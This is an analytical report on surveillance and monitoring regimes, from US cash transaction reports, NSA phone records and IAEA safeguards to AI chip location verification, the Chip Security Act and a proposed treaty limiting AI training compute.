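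The Treasury has never adjusted the $10,000 threshold for inflation. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, puts the equivalent in 2023 money at about $72,880. If the threshold had kept pace with prices, banks would have filed at least 90% fewer cash reports in every year since 2014. Institutions filed 12.9 million of these reports in fiscal year 2002. In fiscal year 2025 they filed 21.5 million, along with 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

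The rule covered more ordinary transactions each year without any official having to propose the change. This isn't function creep in the strict sense, because the purpose of the reports stayed the same.

FinCEN also added fields to the form, such as gender and industry code, when electronic filing became compulsory in 2013, because police had said they would be useful. GAO found that filers now enter the customer's gender on 77% of cash reports, but about 60% of law enforcement agencies rarely or never use it. One large bank told GAO that it takes the details of anyone who handles $500 or more in cash, in case that person's transactions for the day add up to $10,000.

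### What investigators do with the reports

Institutions filed about 167 million cash reports between fiscal years 2014 and 2023, and law enforcement agencies opened 5.4% of them in that time through FinCEN's search portal. Some agencies also copy the database into their own systems. When GAO included those copies in its count for 2023, the share of reports opened that year was under 3%. Both figures are an imprecise measure of how many reports were read, because an agency may download 5,000 at once without reading any, and an investigator who reads only the summary on a results page leaves no record of opening the report.

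Yet 91% of agencies told GAO that the reports were important to their work. Both findings can be true because investigators search the database by name, so it can be useful even if most reports are never read. A better test of their value is whether investigators could manage without the cash reports. About 90% of agencies said they could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64% said they would have worked about as efficiently.

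FinCEN's figures for federal tax investigators support the same conclusion. In fiscal year 2025, 11.7% of their new investigations began with a report from the database. Of those, 9.2% began with a cash report (about 1% of all new investigations), and nearly all the rest began with a suspicious activity report.

The tax investigators can reasonably reply that doubling the threshold would remove at least half of the reports they use, since the median cash report in their cases records a little over $12,000, according to the IRS, the US tax service. Police officials also told GAO that criminals split up their deposits to avoid the threshold, and banks then report those deposits as suspicious. A count of opened reports doesn't capture that effect. But criminals would also have to split their deposits to stay under a $20,000 threshold, so this supports having a threshold more than keeping the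 current one.

GAO's most basic criticism is that FinCEN has set no performance goals for cash reports, so nobody can tell whether the reports are useful enough. FinCEN agreed to address this.

The uses of the database have widened. Congress added terrorist financing to the act's purposes, and tax investigators have searched cash reports for fraud against pandemic relief schemes. In fiscal year 2025, 464 agencies could search the database directly, and total searches exceeded 63.9 million. Carole House, a former Treasury and White House official, considers this breadth a strength. She argues in *Carole House testifies to House Financial Services Committee* that sanctions, fraud recovery and tax administration all rely on records of certain financial activity that people with lawful authority can see. Critics would call the same facts function creep. However, the original act called for reports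 that were useful to law enforcement in general, a purpose so broad that few of the later uses clearly fall outside it.

### Who pays for the reports and who defends them

The law also requires most financial institutions to train staff, appoint someone to oversee compliance and arrange independent tests of their programmes. Software firms and consultants sell help with these requirements. Companies that sell automated systems told GAO that the systems are better than human tellers at spotting cash transactions and adding them up. Three representatives of banks and credit unions said that automation had increased the number of reports.

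Nobody has a reliable figure for the total cost. FinCEN's estimate works out at about $3.40 per cash report, while some banks told GAO that the true figure was between $10 and $81. For 21.5 million reports, that gives a range from about $73 million to $1.7 billion a year. The law firm Orrick (2026) describes a letter in which members of Congress put the annual cost of complying with the whole act at $59 billion. That isn't an official count, and the lawmakers were asking for lighter rules. Even at $81 each, cash reports would account for only about 3% of it, so most of the cost would have to come from other duties, such as identity checks and the search for suspicious transactions. The same letter urged FinCEN to encourage monitoring by AI, so banks might end up paying vendors some of what they save under lighter rules.

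Vendors clearly gain from the rules, but police are the most visible defenders of the threshold. An estimated 76% of agencies told GAO that raising it would hurt their ability to fight crime. They receive the reports free, while banks and their customers pay for them. In the 1990s, GAO's *Money Laundering* concluded that institutions could file far fewer reports without harming law enforcement. Congress told the Treasury to review the threshold by January 2022. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the department was still working on it, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*.

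Officials who openly proposed collecting more information have sometimes had to retreat. PolicyRisk's *Border Bucks Beware* records that in 2025 FinCEN ordered money-service businesses near the Mexican border to report cash transactions above $200, then replaced the order with one that started at $1,000. In November 2026 it dropped a plan to collect identifying information on international transfers above $250, leaving the existing $3,000 threshold in place, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026). The $250 plan was a public proposal that opponents could fight for six years, whereas inflation lowered the real value of the cash threshold by far more than anyone could have proposed in public.

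### Phone records after 11 September 2001

The NSA began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk in late 2001, on the president's authority alone. From May 2006 it relied on orders from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a secret court that heard only the government's side. Phone companies handed over the calling and receiving numbers, time and duration of each call, but not what anyone said. The NSA kept the records for five years.

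Before analysts could search the phone records for a number, one of 22 designated officials had to find a reasonable suspicion that it was connected with terrorism. Analysts could then see every number in contact with it, every number in contact with those, and every number one step further out. If each phone had been in contact with 100 others and none of the contacts overlapped, one search would have reached about a million numbers.

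The public learned of the programme in June 2013, when the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents to the Guardian. The government responded with a list of 54 counterterrorism successes, 12 of which had involved the phone records. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency within the executive branch, examined those 12 with access to classified files in its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). It sorted the cases by what the records had achieved, and some fall into more than one row.

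| What the phone records achieved | Cases out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Showed that a foreign suspect or plot had no US contacts | 5 |
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Helped investigators rank urgent leads | 4 |
| Identified an unknown suspect | 1, arguably |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 |
| Uncovered a terrorist plot | 0 |
| Disrupted a terrorist plot | 0 |

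The one newly identified suspect had sent money to a foreign terrorist group but was not planning an attack, and the Board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. It concluded that the programme had shown "minimal value" in protecting the country. It accepted that bulk collection was faster than asking each phone company for records and reached further back in time, but found no case in which these advantages had produced a result that investigators could not have got otherwise. *Statement of Board Members Aditya Bamzai and Jane Nitze* reports that the Board split three to two on key findings about the programme's value.

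The Board also looked for abuse and found no evidence of bad faith. Analysts had broken the rules, mostly by accident, because the system was so large and complicated. The Board named "mission creep" as a danger of any such database but did not report that this had happened. The government had stretched the law much further than it had stretched the programme's purpose. Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. The government had read this as permission for the NSA to collect nearly everyone's call records every day, before any investigation existed. The Board concluded that the statute did not allow this.

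On paper, the programme had many of the limits that defenders of monitoring recommend. A court renewed it about every 90 days, and section 215 had an expiry date. These limits seem to have restricted analysts to counterterrorism, but they did not make anyone ask whether the programme was worth having. Congress postponed the expiry date twice while the programme was running, and nobody reading the law would have guessed that this extended the programme. The Board had no members between January 2008 and August 2012, and its first chairman took office a week before the leak.

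Congress ended bulk collection with the USA Freedom Act of 2015. Under the replacement, phone companies kept the records and the NSA asked for those connected with particular suspects. The new system cost over $100 million in three years and had repeated data errors, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's 2020 report. The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *$100M NSA effort generates few leads* describes two results. The FBI checked a person and took no further action, and a tip about a phone number led to a foreign intelligence investigation.

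The NSA voluntarily closed the replacement programme in 2019, and *Statement of Chairman Adam Klein* notes that the agency also decommissioned the equipment. This is a counterexample to the view that agencies never switch such systems off. The Trump administration still asked Congress to keep the legal power to restart the programme, but Congress let that power lapse in March 2020.

### Body scanners and a former official's client

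On Christmas Day 2009 a passenger tried to blow up an airliner bound for the United States. Michael Chertoff, a former Secretary of Homeland Security, then gave dozens of interviews calling for the government to buy more full-body scanners for airports. *Ex-Homeland Security chief head said to abuse public trust* (Kindy, 2010), published in the Washington Post, reported that Chertoff had said little about the fact that a manufacturer of the scanners was a client of his consultancy, the Chertoff Group. At least one article in which he argued for scanners did carry a disclosure at the end, which Boing Boing (2010) quotes.

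The client was Rapiscan Systems. The government had spent $41.2 million on Rapiscan's scanners by late 2010, according to a news report reposted on the Infowarrior mailing list under the title *Like Duh*. Officials at both firms denied that Rapiscan had paid Chertoff to promote the technology. ProPublica found that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport security, had skipped a required public comment period before installing X-ray scanners.

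The episode closely resembles the critics' account, in which a respected figure responds to a frightening event by promoting a product that a vendor is ready to sell. It doesn't show that scanners were useless or that Chertoff was insincere. In Yandle's terms, he may have been a "Baptist", who sincerely believed in the measure, while his client was a "bootlegger", who stood to profit from it. The vendor's influence was also limited. The Intercept (2015) reports that Rapiscan lost its contract in 2013 after it failed to deliver software to protect passengers' privacy. Airports continued to scan passengers with other machines.

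### Nuclear safeguards

The IAEA's inspections are the best-known example of monitoring a catastrophic technology without monitoring the public. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agree to declare their nuclear material and open it to inspection. The system relies mainly on bookkeeping. If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of material, receives 40 and ships out 30, it should hold 110. If inspectors find 108, the operator has to explain the missing two kilograms, which could be a measurement error or a theft. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, and use cameras and seals to detect tampering between visits.

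In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities. It applied safeguards in 190 countries, 182 of which had comprehensive agreements. Of those, 137 had also accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of the 137. For another 61, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

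Undeclared material is the main weakness of nuclear inspections. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors checked its declared material, sometimes at the same site. The additional protocol responded to that failure. Inspectors did better in North Korea in 1992, when their samples showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. They also found nuclear material at undeclared locations in Iran, as the United States notes in its *U.S. Statement* (2025).

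Inspectors also depend on the country they are inspecting, because they can report gaps in what they know but cannot force their way in. After military attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran stopped sending accounts of its nuclear material. The IAEA carried out two inspections at the Bushehr power plant in late August but had almost no access elsewhere (IAEA 2025). By November, Iran had let inspectors back into nearly all the undamaged facilities, but the IAEA was still waiting for a report on the damaged ones and the material in them (IAEA 2025).

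Nuclear safeguards have not turned into surveillance of populations, largely because only large and unusual plants can make the material for a bomb. Inspectors can watch about 1,300 facilities and leave billions of people alone. There would be no such short list in Bostrom's imagined world of easy nuclear weapons, and an AI treaty modelled on nuclear inspection would face the same problem if dangerous AI ever ran on ordinary computers. Inspectors' powers are also narrow. They answer to an international body, cannot arrest anyone, and enter a country only with its consent. The need for consent protects people from overbearing inspectors, but it also allowed Iran to shut inspectors out.

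### Why some regimes kept growing

Four cases are too few to establish causes, but the differences between them suggest some. One possible cause is how useful the information is for other purposes. A cash report contains a name, an address and a sum of money, which almost any investigator could use, while an account of a country's plutonium has few uses beyond arms control. The customer identity checks proposed for AI companies would create records more like the bank's.

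Useful information does not always spread to other uses, though. Phone records reveal at least as much about a person as cash reports do, and the Board found no sign that the NSA had deliberately used them for anything other than counterterrorism. Access probably explains much of the difference. The NSA let 22 officials approve searches for a single purpose, while FinCEN opened its database to hundreds of agencies investigating nearly every kind of crime.

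It also matters who pays for the monitoring. The NSA's second phone programme cost the government over $100 million, and the agency ended it when the results were poor. Police forces search the cash reports without paying for them, so they have no financial reason to want fewer.

The regimes also differ in what happens when lawmakers do nothing. Once the public knew about the phone programmes, the expiry date in the law began to work as intended, because supporters needed a fresh vote and did not get one. The cash threshold has no expiry date. GAO has criticised the reporting system since the 1990s, and in July 2026 lawmakers from both parties pressed FinCEN to raise the threshold (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). FinCEN's latest proposal to reform the banks' compliance programmes leaves it at $10,000.

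## Location tracking of AI chips

Governments could inspect advanced AI chips much as they inspect nuclear plants, since very few companies design the chips and most end up in data centres. But a chip is much easier to move than a reactor, and smugglers take advantage of this.

The United States restricts exports of its best AI chips to China. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the research group Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) describes the usual way around the rules. A shell company in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. *The Chip Security Act*, published by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the campaigning arm of an organisation concerned with catastrophic AI risk, cites an estimate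 that 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion were smuggled in 2024. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, said in October 2026 that the known smuggling was insignificant beside the computing capacity China already had, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

Location verification, a method of confirming roughly where a chip is, would let exporters check whether a chip sold to Malaysia had stayed there.

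### Timing a chip's reply

GPS is little use for this, because its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. The leading alternative times a signal's journey to the chip and back. GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026), a paper that a seller of location checks wrote with an advocacy group, describes the method, which has four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, which is a fresh piece of data that nobody could have predicted.
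2. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key that its manufacturer built into it. The signature proves that the reply comes from that chip and not from software imitating it.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.
4. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a message and receives the reply 10 milliseconds later, the chip is at most 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km away, which is consistent with Malaysia. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so the round trip over fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds. Radio signals travel about one and a half times as fast, but the round trip would still take more than 17 milliseconds.

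By timing a chip, one server can only place it somewhere inside a circle around that server. If several servers time the same chip, the chip must be where their circles overlap. The servers also time one another so that nobody can secretly move one.

A smuggler couldn't use a computer in Malaysia to answer for a chip in China unless someone had copied the chip's key. Without the key, the computer would have to forward each challenge to China and wait for the signature, and the delay would reveal the distance. GeoComply describes the key as unextractable, but researchers extracted comparable keys from Intel processors in 2018, so buyers of such a system should want that claim tested.

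Real readings are less precise than the formula suggests because cables go around mountains and undersea obstacles, busy networks hold up data for a few milliseconds, and equipment inside the data centre adds more delay. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the radius of the circle. Since these delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is, a fast reply shows that the chip is nearby, but a slow one may just reflect a busy network. Operators can partly correct for this by repeating the test and keeping the fastest reply.

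The Action Fund puts the accuracy at about 50 miles, or 80 km. To place a chip within that radius using one server, the reply would have to arrive within 0.8 milliseconds, so the server would need to be very close to the chip. IAPS estimates that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Most checks wouldn't need such accuracy. An error of hundreds of kilometres is acceptable for distinguishing Malaysia from China, though not northern Vietnam from southern China.

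Developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips, using ordinary Google cloud servers. This shows that the basic technique works, but not how a global system would perform against smugglers with billions of dollars at stake.

### What a location leaves out

A chip that is switched off or disconnected from the internet cannot respond to a location check. Some secure data centres stay offline deliberately, so a missing response doesn't prove smuggling, and a tracking system needs another way to check on these chips. Physical inspection is the obvious option, but chips can be moved afterwards. GeoComply's paper cites a news report that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used chips that had been installed in data centres outside China. After the chips passed inspection, someone dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China. Regular timed checks would at least have shown that the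 chips had stopped responding.

A chip's location also doesn't identify its user. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes mandatory tracking, points out that a chip in Singapore could belong to Google's regional cloud or to a Chinese shell company training an AI model. Chinese companies can also rent chips in foreign data centres and use them over the internet without moving them. Congress is considering a separate bill on remote access, according to The Standard.

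Infobae notes that tracking doesn't disable a stolen chip. Its main use would be to identify companies that let chips be diverted, so that suppliers could stop selling to them. This would do little to punish a shell company that planned to close anyway, but the supplier would learn of the diversion sooner and could halt the next shipment.

False alarms matter much less in chip tracking than in Bostrom's panopticon. Chip smuggling is fairly common, so a larger share of the alarms would be real. A false alarm caused by, say, a slow network would usually lead to a query or a site visit, not to prison.

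### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with supporters from both parties. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan called for the government to explore location verification. Michael Kratsios, one of the plan's architects, confirmed that officials were discussing software or physical changes to chips, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

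The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026. In June, Huizenga proposed a revised version as an amendment to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. By November the Senate's version of the defence bill contained the Act and two other measures on chip exports to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The administration had discussed the three measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

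Eastland reported for Bloomberg on 4 December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to include all three in the final defence bill with minimal changes. Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Banking Committee, gave the last approval on 3 December. The Act was likely to become law, but the leaders had not yet released the final text and Congress still had to pass it.

The bill changed a good deal between the two versions compared in the table. The first is the House bill of May 2025, *Chip Security Act* (Huizenga), and the second is the June amendment, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026).

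| | May 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirements | 180 days | One year |
| What exported chips need | Location verification | Any reliable check for diversion, such as site audits, company attestations or timed replies |
| Later additions that officials must study | Checks on workloads, ways to alter illicitly acquired chips, and other methods | Ways to prevent tampering, and other methods against unauthorised use |
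| Purposes of those additions | Compliance, smuggling, and any security or foreign policy objective the Secretary of Commerce considers appropriate | Mainly compliance, smuggling and US technology leadership |
| Government record of chips and users | Allowed | Allowed |
| Kill switches and hardware changes | No limiting clause | The text does not direct the Secretary to require them |

The original bill left a lot of room for function creep. Workload checks would examine what a chip was computing as well as where it was, and the clause on foreign policy objectives would have let officials add requirements for almost any reason. In March 2026, the trade group ITI objected to workload checks in DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, arguing that even hinting at them would alarm foreign governments and companies that buy American technology. The June amendment drops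 the foreign policy clause and doesn't mention workload checks. It still lets the Secretary study "any other method" of preventing unauthorised use, so workload checks could return.

### Powers and limits in the June text

The amendment would let the Secretary of Commerce keep a record of the location and current end user of each exported chip. To do so, the Secretary could demand information from anyone who designs, makes, sells, guards or distributes the chips. The tracking method could vary by region and company. For example, a trusted American cloud provider might only have to attest that its chips were accounted for, while a new distributor in a smuggling hub might face timed checks.

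Officials would also have to review possible "enhancements" within two years and then annually for another three. The Secretary could make an enhancement compulsory up to two years after the review that recommended it, so new requirements could still take effect about seven years after the law did. The reviews would then end, but the amendment sets no expiry date for the tracking or the record and no deadline for deleting entries, although it does apply existing export law's confidentiality rules. The Secretary could waive the requirements with 30 days' notice to Congress if, among other conditions, they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness.

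The amendment doesn't apply to chips inside the United States, and it covers only chips intended for data centres, which excludes gaming cards in home computers. The Action Fund's estimate works out at roughly $36,000 to $50,000 per smuggled chip, so very few end users would be private individuals. The tracking would therefore mainly monitor organisations, and the record would contain much less personal information than a bank's report on a cash deposit. The record could still be valuable for other purposes, because a list of who owns American chips abroad, and where, would interest intelligence agencies and trade negotiators.

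The clause on kill switches provides that nothing in the section "may be construed to direct" the Secretary to require one, or to require physical changes to hardware for location checks. But it doesn't forbid officials to require a kill switch under some other power, and the same list leaves the department's existing enforcement authority unchanged.

Some critics think the Act demands too little. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) argues that a company might predict "periodic" inspections and move incriminating equipment beforehand, so they should be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are. Shao (2026), in a note for a New York University law journal, calls the bill well-intentioned but criticises its ambiguous language and lack of enforcement mechanisms. The June amendment partly addresses the enforcement problem by treating any breach as a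 violation of export control law, but the bill remains ambiguous because the Secretary would decide how strict the checks were.

### Smuggling to China, not catastrophe

The Act's sponsors justified it almost entirely by rivalry with China. Huizenga's 2025 bill opened with a list of aims that included protecting chips from diversion and theft, making the United States more competitive, and allowing larger shipments to allies. It didn't mention extinction, loss of control or engineered pathogens. Among the bill's supporters, the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) described an "AI arms race with the Chinese Communist Party", and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party warned of chips reaching adversaries that threatened American troops and the economy. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the bill responded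 to that committee's finding that DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips. The June amendment also calls for annual reports on how China's missile force uses AI.

People who worry about catastrophic AI risk were nevertheless involved. The Center for AI Safety, whose Action Fund campaigned for the Act, published the 2023 statement on extinction. Researchers at IAPS estimated the costs, and James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute argued that Nvidia's chips already contained the key that tracking needs. The Action Fund's public case was about smuggling and American advantage. The simpler explanation for this is that it shared a goal with politicians who cared about China and used the argument most likely to persuade them, though a suspicious reader could conclude that it was hiding its real motive.

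The Act's design also suggests that preventing catastrophe wasn't its main purpose. The Act wouldn't apply to a company that trained a dangerous model in Texas on chips that were never exported. Someone trying to prevent AI disasters would start with the United States, where several of the leading developers are based, and would probably want a register of all large chip clusters. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that location verification made sense as policy only while the US government cared about restricting China's access to chips.

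The Act is therefore poor evidence that an AI risk narrative leads to monitoring, and better evidence that national rivalry over AI does. Tracking could still help people who fear catastrophe, because locating exported chips is part of what a government would need to do to enforce an international agreement on AI. But Congress would have to extend tracking to chips inside the United States, which the June text excludes.

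### GeoComply's advocacy and Nvidia's resistance

GeoComply sells location checks to companies in heavily regulated industries and has its technology on more than 200 million devices. In a February 2026 paper, GeoComply and the American Security Fund, a non-profit that promotes American leadership in technology, urged Congress to pass the Act. They predicted that location verification would probably be the main way to comply, although the bill also allowed physical inspections. They cited financial sanctions rules as a precedent, since banks and cryptocurrency exchanges already use location data to avoid serving people in sanctioned countries.

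This fits the critics' account of vendors who lobby for a requirement that their own products could meet. The paper identifies GeoComply as a location company, so readers can take its interest into account, and other sources support the paper's main technical claim. Transformer's account of the method relies on researchers who don't sell it, though the publication disclosed that the Future of Life Institute funds its publisher. According to Infobae, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre, concluded in September 2026 that timed checks were also the cheapest option.

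GeoComply's paper appeared nine months after the bill, which suggests that the company didn't create the demand for location tracking. It may not gain much from that demand either. IAPS researchers estimated that the firmware update for tracking might cost less than $1 million, and chip designers could run the checks themselves. A vendor could charge far more than the servers cost, but it would have to compete with companies that already control the chips.

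Nvidia, the largest company affected, opposed location tracking for most of the debate. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who co-sponsored the Act, recalled Nvidia's representatives telling him privately, in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). He added that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

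Foster's account is one politician's memory of a private conversation, but Nvidia's products make it credible. In December 2025 the company introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that helps customers monitor their chips and can show which country the chips are in. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use the software, so that the Commerce Department could audit the location and identity of those companies' chips. The tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. This undermines the claim that tracking is infeasible, but doesn't address the narrower complaint that nobody has tested tracking against determined smugglers.

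Political pressure on Nvidia had grown sharply by then. US authorities were investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia chips, on suspicion of smuggling them to China. Huang briefly resigned in November after reports about his relationship with a Megaspeed executive. Foster said the scandal had increased support for the Act among his colleagues. On 3 December, Huang acknowledged to the Senate that smugglers had taken Nvidia chips to China, according to El Día's *Nvidia bajo presión*.

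Regulatory capture is a poor explanation of how the Act came about, because a company that wanted tracking rules to hold back its rivals would have supported them from the start. Capture could become a problem once the rules take effect, because Nvidia earns money from every chip it sells, including those later smuggled, and its own software might provide the evidence that its customers are complying. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse to use the software. Under such an arrangement, independent audits would matter more than the choice of tracking technology.

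### Security objections and the Clipper chip

Nvidia publicly objected on grounds of security as well as feasibility. In August 2025, after Chinese authorities questioned the safety of its chips, the company said there was no such thing as a good secret backdoor, meaning a hidden way around a product's security controls. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argued more fully against the 2025 bill, saying that manufacturers sell the same chips in the United States and allied countries, so an attacker who found a flaw in the tracking system might learn the location of chips in military or government systems. If the system could also disable chips, the attacker might be able to shut down a hospital or a power grid.

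The Center compared the proposal with the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the NSA developed in 1993. The chip scrambled calls and data but attached a "Law Enforcement Access Field", which let the government recover the key and decrypt the message. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could forge the field and keep the encryption while shutting the government out. The Center wrongly describes this serious flaw as one that allowed unauthorised access through the backdoor. Only one commercial phone used the chip, and political support for it collapsed.

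The Action Fund gives several reasons why location verification is different:

- The Clipper chip gave the government access to what people said, while timed replies reveal only roughly where a chip is.
- The Clipper chip was new hardware with a secret algorithm, while a software update could add location checks to existing chips.
- Nvidia's chips can already prove their identity to a remote server, so the checks would extend a feature that customers use.
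- Companies would run the checks and tell the government only when they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

The point about content is the strongest, since a system can't leak a chip's work if it can't read it. The Clipper chip caused alarm mainly because it could expose private conversations. The point about software is weaker than it looks. An update avoids new hardware flaws, but software has flaws too, and an update that reaches every exported chip is an attractive target for attackers. Whether that adds much danger depends on how well the tracking code is separated from the rest of the chip.

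The Action Fund misleadingly says that data would stay with companies unless there was a problem to report, but both the 2025 bill and the June amendment let the government keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. The Fund also claims that the Act "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches, but the clause only says that the Act doesn't direct officials to require any mechanism that might hinder a chip's functions or meaningfully weaken its security.

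Blaze's discovery should concern supporters of tracking more than people worried about privacy. The Clipper chip failed partly because users could defeat the monitoring while keeping the product's benefits. Smugglers would want to do the same, by copying a key or altering the software that answers the challenge. The June amendment includes a request for officials to estimate what it would cost to defeat the checks on a large scale. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Tom Cotton (2026), the lead sponsors conceded that "no tool is foolproof".

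Opponents also worry that customers will lose trust in American chips. ITI predicted that Chinese companies would advertise their products as free of tracking, and proposed giving the Commerce Department more staff to enforce the existing rules. More staff would help whether or not Congress required tracking. The Action Fund replies that the alternative to tracking is often to restrict sales to whole regions, which would drive customers away faster. This reply gained some support in November 2026, when the Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to countries including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which Chinese companies had used to get computing power. A legitimate buyer in Malaysia would probably prefer a tracked chip to no chip. But tracking wouldn't fully address the department's concern, since Chinese companies could still rent chips that remained in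 those countries.

### Foster's plan for licensed chips

Foster told Reuters in 2025 that he planned a bill to track chips and to prevent them from starting up without a proper licence under the export rules. The Chip Security Act deals mainly with tracking. In November 2026 he announced that he would introduce a stricter bill the following year, which would require operators to have a licence for advanced processors and each processor to verify its licence before going online.

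Under the Act, a chip that moved to China would keep working, and the government would at best find out. A licensing law would let the government stop a chip from working by refusing or withdrawing its licence. That power is very close to the kill switch that the Action Fund says it doesn't want. A foreign hospital or research laboratory that relied on American chips would depend on the US government's continued approval, and a fault in the licensing system could stop legitimate work in many countries at once.

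Licensing could also do more than tracking to reduce catastrophic AI risk. If it covered chips inside the United States, the government could refuse permission to a developer whose training run it considered dangerous, whereas tracking would only show where the chips were. The same power would let a government favour friendly companies or punish hostile ones.

Foster has announced his plan openly and Congress would have to vote on it, so it isn't hidden function creep. The Act could still make that vote easier to win. By then the Commerce Department might have a record of exported chips and their users, and chip designers would have working ways to identify each chip remotely. Lawmakers would be deciding whether to add a control to an existing system, a smaller step than creating the whole system.

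## Worldwide monitoring of computing to enforce limits on AI

The Chip Security Act would require tracking of exported chips, mainly because Congress worries about China. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, want governments to track AI chips worldwide because they fear human extinction. MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, explain that fear in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, would wipe out humanity if anyone built it with methods like today's.

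Four of their colleagues have drafted a treaty to prevent this. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt until developers can build superintelligence safely, possibly for decades. They think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify it. The halt would have to be worldwide because they estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone. They accept that governments don't yet want such a treaty.

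### Training limits and a register of chips

Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the draft instead limits the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform during training.

- Training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations would be illegal.
- For training between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, a developer would have to report the plan in advance, show officials all the code and data, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
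- Training below 10<sup>22</sup> would need no permission.

A separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> operations would apply to further training of models that existed before the treaty. The main ban would start below the amount of computing developers were already using in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, and by the middle of that year between 50 and 100 models had passed 10<sup>24</sup>. The reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order was a hundred times higher than the treaty's threshold for banning training.

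Inspectors can enforce such limits only if they know where the chips are. Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into facilities declared to the coalition. It would register the chips' location, type, quantity and serial numbers, update the register at least every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. Companies would keep ownership of their chips, though some would have to use them remotely.

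A register doesn't show what the chips are computing. The draft therefore allows for permanent inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power use and remote switches that could disable the chips. Inspectors could also rerun a job to check that the operator had described it honestly. Scher and colleagues note that training needs much faster connections between chips than inference (running a finished model). Slower cables could therefore prevent training while still allowing inference.

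| Measure | Who is watched | What officials would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Training limits | AI developers | Code, training data and copies of the model |
| Chip register | Owners of data centres | Location, number and movement of chips |
| Production controls | Chip factories | Output, sales and installation |
| On-site checks | Data centres | Power use and the jobs that chips are running |
| Short-notice inspections | States | Whether a suspected site is hiding chips or training |
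| Research limits | Individual researchers | Their jobs and what they are working on |

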